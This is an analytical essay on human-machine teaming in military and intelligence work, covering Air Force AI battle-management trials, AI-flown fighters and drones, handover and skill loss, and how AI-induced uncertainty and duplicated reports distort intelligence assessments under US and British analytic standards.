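The alternative is delegation, in which a third piece of software, called a rejector, sends each case either to the machine or to the person. The ideal rule is simple. The person should get a case if

P(person is right | what the rejector can see) > the machine's highest score.

Nalisnick and colleagues show that a rejector minimizes errors only if it can identify the cases in which the person is better than the machine. The more fine-grained the person's expertise, the more information the rejector needs about the cases she handles well. A rejector with enough information to identify those cases perfectly might also be able to do most of her job.

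Sometimes the rejector lacks information it needs, however much data it is trained on. Suppose 100 images look alike to the software, and the machine gets 90 percent of them right. For half of them, the analyst has also read an intercepted radio message and is right 98 percent of the time. For the other half, she has no message and is right 70 percent of the time.

The rejector has no information about which images have messages. It uses only the analyst's average accuracy of 84 percent, which is below the machine's 90, so it sends every image to the machine and the team gets 90 right. A rejector with information about the messages would send the analyst those 50 images and the machine the rest, for 49 + 45 = 94 correct answers. Without that information, the team loses the analyst's help in the cases where she has information the machine lacks. A person is most useful in such cases, as with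 the approval of strikes.

Combining the two answers loses less here, because the software always receives the analyst's answer. If she disagrees with the machine, the chance that the machine is right falls from 90 percent to about 63 percent. The software would still choose the machine's answer, but 63 percent may be low enough to justify another drone pass. A simpler remedy is to let the analyst take over any case on which she has information of her own. That depends on her knowing when her information is good, which people sometimes misjudge.

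### The Air Force's battle-management exercises

The US Air Force has run the best-publicised military trials of human-machine teams. In its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), software developers spend about two weeks in Las Vegas with air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. The developers build AI tools there, and the battle managers try them in simulated combat. A follow-on called MASH joined tools from several companies into one sequence.

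| Exercise | Task | People without AI | Reported result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Decide what can be done about a target or event | Baseline | Teams decided seven times faster, and the software produced three times as many valid solutions |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, not all workable |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Build complete plans | About 19 minutes, 48% workable | Under a minute, 97% workable for the best tool |
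| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | One assignment in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six in the same time, by one captain's account |

The speed-up is too large to dismiss, but the designs make the other gains hard to interpret. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) explains that the battle managers in DASH 1 worked first without the tools and then with them in a similar scenario. Some of the improvement could therefore come from practice. Having half the crews start with the tools would have controlled for this. The MASH figure has the same weakness, because the captain compared his team's work with its work a week earlier. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, also by Henley, adds that developers sat directly behind the battle managers and changed the tools in response to their comments, which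 is support that a headquarters at war wouldn't have.

The accounts of DASH 2 seem to conflict. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software was about as accurate as people, while a general who worked on the project said that some of its plans wouldn't work. Both can be true if the human plans had faults too. One change to an algorithm would reportedly have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to over 90 percent. At 70 percent, a tool that produced 6,000 solutions an hour would produce 1,800 bad ones. Some errors were not easy to spot, such as the infrared-guided weapons that, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the software proposed without properly accounting for the weather.

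DASH 3 produced the most striking numbers, with 97 percent for the best of several AI tools against 48 percent for the human operators. The Air Force could identify the best tool only after seeing the results. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Col. John Ohlund, who directed the exercise, gives further reasons for caution. He had deliberately set the operators problems outside their normal training and put them under stress. One operator had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone got about 20 pages of briefing material, but the company behind the best tool had first cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that building such plans is one of 13 steps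 towards an order that forces can carry out.

DASH 3 also did little to test the weakness that DASH 2 had exposed, because a tool could do well in it and still choose the wrong sensor for fog. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the simulation couldn't fully include weather, so organisers introduced its effects by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed.

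The published results come from the Air Force itself, mostly through its public affairs staff. Its 711th Human Performance Wing, which studies how people work with equipment, collected data on performance and workload in DASH 2. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes a later exercise in which a Space Force officer led the crew and the wing helped analyze workload. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said that analysis of MASH was still under way but that early trends resembled the previous results.

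None of the published figures compares people alone, the software alone and the two together on the same problems, so they can't show complementarity. DASH 1 compares people with teams, and DASH 3 compares people with software. The DASH 3 result also raises doubt about whether people would improve on the software, because battle managers whose own plans worked 48 percent of the time would have to find the 3 percent of the best tool's plans that didn't. Checking a plan may be easier than writing one, but the exercise would need to measure that. One lieutenant called some of the AI's plans "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. A trial could measure how many of those plans her team repaired and how many good ones it spoiled.

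### AI-flown fighters and uncrewed wingmen

Air-combat trials have mostly pitted machines against people. In August 2020 the US defence research agency DARPA held a simulated dogfight in which a program from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot five to nil. The program had perfect information about its opponent's position, which no real sensor provides, and the aircraft could use only guns.

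DARPA and the Air Force then moved to a modified F-16, the X-62A, which made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 and flew against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots on board could take over but, according to DARPA, didn't have to during the dogfights. The agencies did not publish who won. In May 2024 the same aircraft carried Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, at more than 550 miles an hour as it pursued a crewed jet (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). Kendall said after landing that he would trust the software to decide whether to fire weapons. These flights show that software can put a fighter through hard maneuvers close to another aircraft, but they provide little evidence about how well a pilot and an uncrewed wingman fight together.

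Trials of wingmen are newer. In 2025 the pilots of an F-16 and an F-15E each controlled two XQ-58A drones in an air-combat training exercise. In December 2025 an Australian MQ-28 drone, working with a crewed fighter and a radar aircraft, shot down a target drone with a missile. The armed forces and manufacturers that ran these trials also announced the results. One successful shot shows that the links between the three aircraft can work, but it is nearly worthless as a measure of reliability, because the calculation used earlier for clean trials puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 95 percent.

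A useful trial would have several pilots fly the same missions with uncrewed wingmen, with crewed wingmen and with none. It would also count what the pilots missed while directing the drones, because a drone that shoots well but distracts its pilot at the wrong moment could make the pair less safe.

### Handover and skill loss

A team also has to keep working when one member stops doing its part. A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Onnasch and colleagues found that more automation improved routine performance but made people worse at coping when it failed. The harm was greatest when the automation went beyond analysing information to choosing actions, as the DASH tools do.

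Taking over from an automated system takes time because the person first has to work out what is happening. Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control from an automated car when there was no emergency. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. A fighter at 550 miles an hour would cover more than six kilometres in 26 seconds. Unlike most drivers, pilots train for emergencies, but a pilot directing two drones has more to catch up on.

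Air France Flight 447 shows how a handover can go wrong even with a trained crew. In 2009 ice blocked the airliner's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots had to fly by hand at night with unreliable speed readings, and they pulled the nose up and stalled. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. The autopilot had handed over control when its speed data failed, which was also when the crew's task was hardest.

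Maathuis and Cools model such a moment in software. In their simulation of an officer and an AI agent planning a strike, the agent's authority changes according to

rate of change in authority = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty.

In the simulation, the agent's authority rises for the first half hour. Then trust collapses too quickly for the controls to reduce that authority gradually, and the officer abruptly gets the work back. This is a plausible picture of a bad handover, but the simulation used assumed values and had no human participants. One of the model's equations also appears to be backwards, since as printed it lowers the officer's mental workload when more work is manual. The idea of withdrawing authority in steps, early enough for the person to catch up, doesn't depend on the simulation.

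People also lose skills they don't use. A Polish study published in 2025 examined colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28 percent of these before their clinics introduced an AI aid and in 22 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics may have contributed. In 2014, Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots and found that the pilots' hand-flying had held up fairly well, but many had trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position and deciding what to do next without the automation.

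In the earlier example, suppose the person's accuracy falls from 80 to 70 percent while the machine's stays at 90. They now disagree on 34 vehicles in 100 instead of 26, and the person has to settle over 79 percent of the disagreements correctly, up from 69, for the team to be more accurate than the machine alone. A team can therefore get worse with no change to its software. Regular practice without the machine takes time, but it also shows commanders how well their people would cope if they lost it. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, years after dropping it, partly out of concern about dependence on satellites.

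### When communications fail

An enemy can force a handover from human to machine by jamming the radio link. A drone that needs a person's approval before it fires can then no longer get it, so someone must decide before take-off whether the drone should turn back, circle until the link returns, or continue the mission. If it continues, the human is out of the loop for the rest of the mission, even if the rules normally require a person's approval.

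When a drone loses contact with its operator, continuing the attack is sometimes the sensible choice. Ukrainian forces have fitted attack drones with software that, if jamming cuts the link, steers them over the last stretch to a target a person has already picked. In a 2025 report for CSIS, a Washington research institute, Kateryna Bondar estimated that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. The estimate doesn't come from a controlled trial, but the effect is large and has an obvious cause, since the drone no longer needs the link to reach its target. The person's decision may still become outdated after the link fails. If a bus then stops beside the target, nobody can call the drone off.

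The crew also needs a plan for losing the link. A pilot whose drone wingmen may return to base when jammed has to know in advance whether she will fight without them. This is another case of mutual predictability, and a unit can rehearse it by cutting the link without warning during exercises.

### Kendall's case for letting the machine act

Kendall has since argued for taking people out of some tasks altogether. Stassis (2026), in *‘Let the AI do it’*, reports that Kendall claimed at a July discussion that machines can sometimes outperform human operators. Kendall ran the Air Force from 2021 to 2025, and ChinaTalk's *Iran and the DIB with SecAF Frank Kendall* introduces him as the author of the book *Lethal Autonomy*.

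Some cases support him. If the person in the earlier example settled 60 percent of disagreements correctly, the team would get about 88 vehicles in 100 right, two fewer than the machine alone. When there is no time to settle a disagreement, as in the last seconds before a missile hits, the person can only get in the way. Auto GCAS is a good precedent because it does one thing, its success is easy to measure, and a false alarm usually wastes a few seconds of flying.

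A team that identifies 88 vehicles correctly may be preferable to a machine that identifies 90 correctly if the person's interventions save school buses. The machine's accuracy also has to be measured in the conditions where it will act alone, because nobody will be watching for signs that those conditions have changed. And if people no longer take part in the task, they will gradually lose the skills they need to take it back.

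Kendall's argument therefore seems strongest for flying, evading missiles and guiding a weapon to a target a person has just chosen. It is much weaker for deciding what to attack. Software that can outmanoeuvre a good pilot may be unable to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken radio. In the dogfight trials, people had already decided which aircraft was the opponent.

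## How uncertainty passes from AI to intelligence judgments

Intelligence analysts try to work out who an opponent is and what they plan to do. They can seldom be certain, so the general or minister who reads their work needs to know how unsure they are. AI adds more uncertainty, and this uncertainty can go unreported as a claim passes from one person or program to the next.

### One claim in four versions

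In this invented example, an agency wants to know whether an enemy brigade will cross a river this week.

| Stage | Text | What has gone missing |
|---|---|---|
| Raw report | "A driver told our informant that his brigade might take bridging equipment to the river this week, perhaps for an exercise. We recruited the informant last month." | Nothing yet |
| Language model's summary | "The brigade is expected to take bridging equipment to the river this week." | "Might", the possible exercise, and the fact that a new informant heard this second-hand |
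| Analyst's assessment | "The brigade will probably cross the river this week. We have moderate confidence in this judgment, which two reports support." | The fact that one of the two "reports" is the model's summary of the other |
| Minister's briefing | "The brigade is about to cross the river." | Any sign of doubt |

An AI summary can make a report sound more certain without inventing anything, because words like "might" are easy to cut. *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran et al., 2025) describes a German analysis tool that shortens texts mainly by leaving out parts of sentences, which can remove such caveats. Other settings produced summaries with too much general knowledge from the model's training, so a reader could attribute a claim to a source that never made it.

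People drop doubts from intelligence even without a language model, as happened with the analyst's note about the school in Minab. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, an opinion article by people who build intelligence programmes, argues that finished documents usually leave out the alternative explanations and source problems the analyst weighed. It proposes storing the whole chain of reasoning as data that a reader could open. If they had time, the minister's staff could then trace "about to cross" back to "might".

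### What the American standards require

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies produced a badly mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. According to the National Intelligence University, it contained unexplained statements of confidence. Congress responded in 2004 by requiring reviews of whether intelligence products properly express uncertainty. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, put this requirement into practice in 2007 with Intelligence Community Directive 203. It approved revisions in 2015 and 2023, according to its page on the *IC Analytic Standards*.

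The directive, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysts to describe the quality of the sources, data and methods behind a judgment, including their age and any chance of deception. Analysts must separate what a source reported from what they assume or conclude, and consider other explanations, such as an exercise. A companion directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires a numbered endnote wherever a judgment or a level of confidence depends on a source.

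To express likelihood, meaning the chance that something is true or will happen, analysts choose from fixed terms:

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
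| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

In the directive, confidence means how well founded a judgment is. It depends on the amount and quality of the source material, the logic, and how well the analyst understands the subject. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times can say with high confidence that heads has an even chance. The same person might also give an obscure general a "roughly even chance" of retiring this year, but with low confidence. The difference matters to a commander because one new report could greatly change a low-confidence estimate, so that report may be worth waiting for.

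The directive forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A hurried reader of "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" might remember only "high" and "attack".

### Why a model's score is neither

Suppose a detector labels a truck in a drone image as a bridge carrier, with a score of 92 percent. Even if the score is calibrated, it gives only the chance that the label is right. Suppose also that armies cross within a week 40 percent of the time when they have brought up a bridge carrier and 10 percent of the time when they haven't. The likelihood of a crossing is then

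0.92 × 40% + 0.08 × 10% ≈ 38%,

which the directive calls "unlikely". An analyst who copied the 92 percent into the assessment would have written "very likely".

The score isn't a level of confidence either. It doesn't reflect whether the image is a week old, or whether the 40 percent is based on fifty past cases or two. It may also fail to reveal a good decoy. An analyst has to weigh all of this before choosing between "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence.

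A language model can also write words such as "likely" itself, and may use them differently from the directive. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) compared many models' readings of probability words with a benchmark drawn from 20 studies of people. Most models ranked the words in the usual order of probability and came close to human readings, but a few converted between words and numbers no more consistently than chance. Readings of "possible", which isn't on the directive's list, varied most.

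*"Very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) emphasizes how models diverge from people, but its human data also show how much people differ from one another. In a 1982 study, the middle half of people's readings of "likely" ranged from 55 to 85 percent. An analyst who asks a model for a draft should therefore supply the directive's table and still check each term against the evidence, because the draft can use an approved term for a probability the evidence doesn't support.

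### Counting one report twice

Before any reports arrive, the analyst puts the odds of a crossing at 1 to 4, a probability of 20 percent. She judges that the driver's report is four times as likely to reach her if the brigade is going to cross as if it isn't. Multiplying the odds by four gives 1 to 1, or 50 percent. A second, independent report of equal strength would raise the odds to 4 to 1, or 80 percent. If the second report is only a model's summary of the first, it adds no evidence and the probability stays at 50 percent.

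The error grows with each copy that the analyst mistakes for a new source:

| What she counts as separate reports | Probability she calculates | Directive's term |
|---|---|---|
| The driver's report | 50% | Roughly even chance |
| Plus a model's summary of it | 80% | Likely or very likely |
| Plus a database entry made from the summary | 94% | Very likely |
| Plus a chatbot's answer drawn from the database | 98% | Almost certain |

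Counting four versions of one driver's remark as separate evidence has turned it into a near certainty without any new information. This mistake also inflates confidence. The scale that Nitzl and colleagues print reserves "high" confidence for good information from several kinds of collection, and four versions of one remark can look as if they came from several kinds.

Often the analyst can't tell whether a second report is independent of the first. Suppose a report like the driver's turns up in 80 percent of cases when a crossing is coming and 20 percent when it isn't, and the analyst initially put the chance of a crossing at 20 percent. Two independent reports would raise that estimate to 80 percent. If there was an even chance that the second report would repeat the first, the two together justify only 60 percent.

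An analyst who reads only the summary has weaker evidence than one who reads the report. If the model summarizes one in ten of the reports that don't point to a crossing as if they did, a summary that points to a crossing is only about 2.9 times as likely when one is coming as when one isn't. The probability of a crossing is then about 42 percent, instead of the 50 percent it would be for an analyst who read the report.

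Agencies made this kind of mistake long before they had language models. Before the Iraq war, US military intelligence circulated almost 100 reports from one informant, code-named Curveball, about mobile biological weapons laboratories. The presidential commission that investigated the failure found that the agencies' judgment on these weapons rested almost entirely on him, and he had made the story up. Copies are harder to spot when a model has reworded them. Endnotes help if each leads to the original report, because the analyst can then see the same report number in two notes. They don't help if the analyst cites the summary itself as a source.

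### The Alan Turing Institute's study for British intelligence

British analysts work under similar rules. They express likelihood with a Probability Yardstick and confidence with an Analytical Confidence Rating. In 2023 GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which assesses intelligence for the government, commissioned a study of how AI fits into this system. For the study, *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts and officials. They then ran an election security exercise with 16 senior officials, using results from an imaginary but plausible classifier.

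The officials questioned the AI results much more closely than they usually question other sources. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to work out why. They would use its results to start an investigation, but wanted support from sources they could interpret before taking drastic action. Those with technical knowledge led the discussion and left others out of parts of it. One participant admitted knowing too little about AI to feel able to decide.

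This caution is hard to interpret, because no comparison group received the same intelligence without a mention of AI. The officials also knew that researchers were watching them, as Hughes and colleagues acknowledge. They may have asked more questions than a minister would when reading a one-page briefing alone.

The study also proposes a way to simplify technical uncertainty before it reaches a minister. The analyst starts with measures such as error rates and the origin of the training data, and reduces them to the model's accuracy and its consistency over time. She then combines these into one rating of "statistical confidence", which helps her choose both the likelihood term and the confidence statement.

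Ministers need something simple, but the merged rating has two weaknesses. A model that is steadily right 80 percent of the time could get the same rating as one that is usually right 95 percent of the time but sometimes fails badly, though only the second needs a check on whether it is currently failing. An analyst who lowers both the likelihood and the confidence because of the same rating may also be counting one doubt twice. The researchers' proposal to keep technical details available on request would help with the first weakness.

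### Experiments with analysts

In the experiment by Nitzl and colleagues, 30 people had limited time to analyse the 2017 poison gas attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun. They all had the same 50 news articles, about a third of which were irrelevant, so finding the right ones was a large part of the task. The researchers randomly gave some participants an AI tool that could search, summarise and highlight names. Participants answered questions, cited a source for each answer, then estimated how likely various statements were.

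Participants with the tool gave better answers, and their estimates were closer to those of experts. They were no more confident in their sources than participants without it. The researchers contrast this with the better results, but it seems to be the correct response, because both groups had the same articles and searching an article faster doesn't make its author more reliable.

The experiment was small, and one of the researchers works for Aleph Alpha, a German AI company. Agreement with experts is also weaker evidence than agreement with the facts, especially for an attack whose cause governments dispute.

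An analyst must also decide whether the raw material is genuine. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) tested 32 US government analysts in 2024. Each judged 40 images, took a 30-minute lesson from an expert and judged another 40. Accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72 percent (95 percent confidence interval for the rise: 2.7 to 15.4 points). If analysts were equally accurate on real and fake images, a verdict of "real" would multiply the odds that an image is genuine by about 2.6 before the lesson and 4.3 after it.

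Most of the gain came from real images, on which accuracy rose by 14.2 points. The analysts had been rejecting real images as well as accepting fakes. Kamali and colleagues varied which images people saw before and after the lesson, so easier images don't explain the gain. Practice on the first 40 images may explain some of it. Image generators have also improved since 2024.

Neither experiment shows whether analysts go back to the original documents when a model offers a summary. *VisPile* (2025) suggests they may not. Six US intelligence analysts each spent an hour using a language-model tool on a practice set of documents, and they mostly tried the features that spared them reading. One said the tool had many "features for not reading documents" and that these were the ones to use. The analysts may have been less careful with practice documents than they are at work, and nobody measured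 their accuracy. But an analyst who reads a summary instead of the driver's report cannot tell that the summary left out "might".

### What the agencies have said

US intelligence agencies are adopting language models quickly. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, expects "AI co-workers" in all the agency's analysis platforms within two years. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* adds that the CIA tested 300 AI projects in a year and that Ellis says people will keep making the important decisions. *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes the agency's director, John Ratcliffe: "We simply can’t afford to wait for a risk-free approach".

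The US agencies' joint threat assessment for 2026 is more cautious. It says AI helps analysts make sense of immense datasets, but warns that people must reduce the risks of AI autonomy before deploying such applications widely, as quoted in *Spies Adopt AI But Doubts Arise About Its Reliability*. Ellis has also said that analysts are still experimenting with how to evaluate, validate and cite AI output, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It*. The article reports that some AI-generated products already reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement.

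None of these accounts gives an error rate. Coverage of the CIA's first report without a human author omits the report's subject, the model used and whether the report was right, so it could have been a digest of foreign news or a forecast of a coup. Britain is no more open. Hughes and colleagues wrote that an unclassified study could not discuss how far the agencies' use of AI had developed. Secrecy protects sources and methods, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether these tools improve intelligence. The agencies could publish how often analysts corrected a model's drafts, since that wouldn't require naming any targets.

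### Whether decision-makers should know that AI was used

In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, published in the CIA's own journal but expressing her views rather than the agency's, Pfaff (2026) recommends that analysts mark which parts of a product came from AI and describe the prompts they used. She argues that a language model can influence how an analyst frames a problem before the analyst has reached any conclusion, and that current rules offer no way to audit that influence. Edmondson, a US naval intelligence analyst, gives another reason to doubt that analysts would notice such influence. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, he argues that platforms built for speed gradually make restraint harder to sustain, usually without causing an immediate error.

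The opposing view is that it is enough for the analyst to own the judgment. *AI and Expertise*, by a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as a task that decision-makers delegate because they can't do it themselves. A minister who has delegated the work has little use for a list of the software involved. Most participants in the British study thought a finished product would seldom need more than a statement that AI had been used. Hughes and colleagues also warn that details about a tool might lead readers to give the tool too much weight.

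A label that says only "AI was used" seems to be of little use. A minister can't tell from it whether the probability is too high or too low, and once every product carries the label, nobody will read it. The radiologists mentioned earlier thought less of advice they believed came from AI, but relied on it anyway.

But ownership only helps if the analyst could have caught the error. If she has read the driver's report herself, her judgment doesn't depend on the summary, so an endnote to the original is enough. But when her judgment depends on a detector's label for a blurred truck, her signature doesn't make the label more accurate. The American directive arguably settles this case already, since it requires analysts to identify the methods behind a judgment.

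A workable rule would be to remove the AI output and see whether the likelihood term or the confidence level changes. If either does, the briefing should explain what the software did, how often it errs at that task and who checked it. In the river example, the minister should hear that the estimate depends on software's identification of one truck.

This rule doesn't cover anything the software didn't show the analyst. Suppose a model sorts 100,000 intercepted messages and shows her the 40 it ranks highest. She can read all 40 and still not know that a discarded message called the whole operation an exercise. She could check a random sample of the rest, but even if she read 300 and found none relevant, the calculation used for clean trials shows there could still be as many as about 1,000 relevant ones. When a judgment depends on a search like this, the minister should know that software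 selected what the analyst read.
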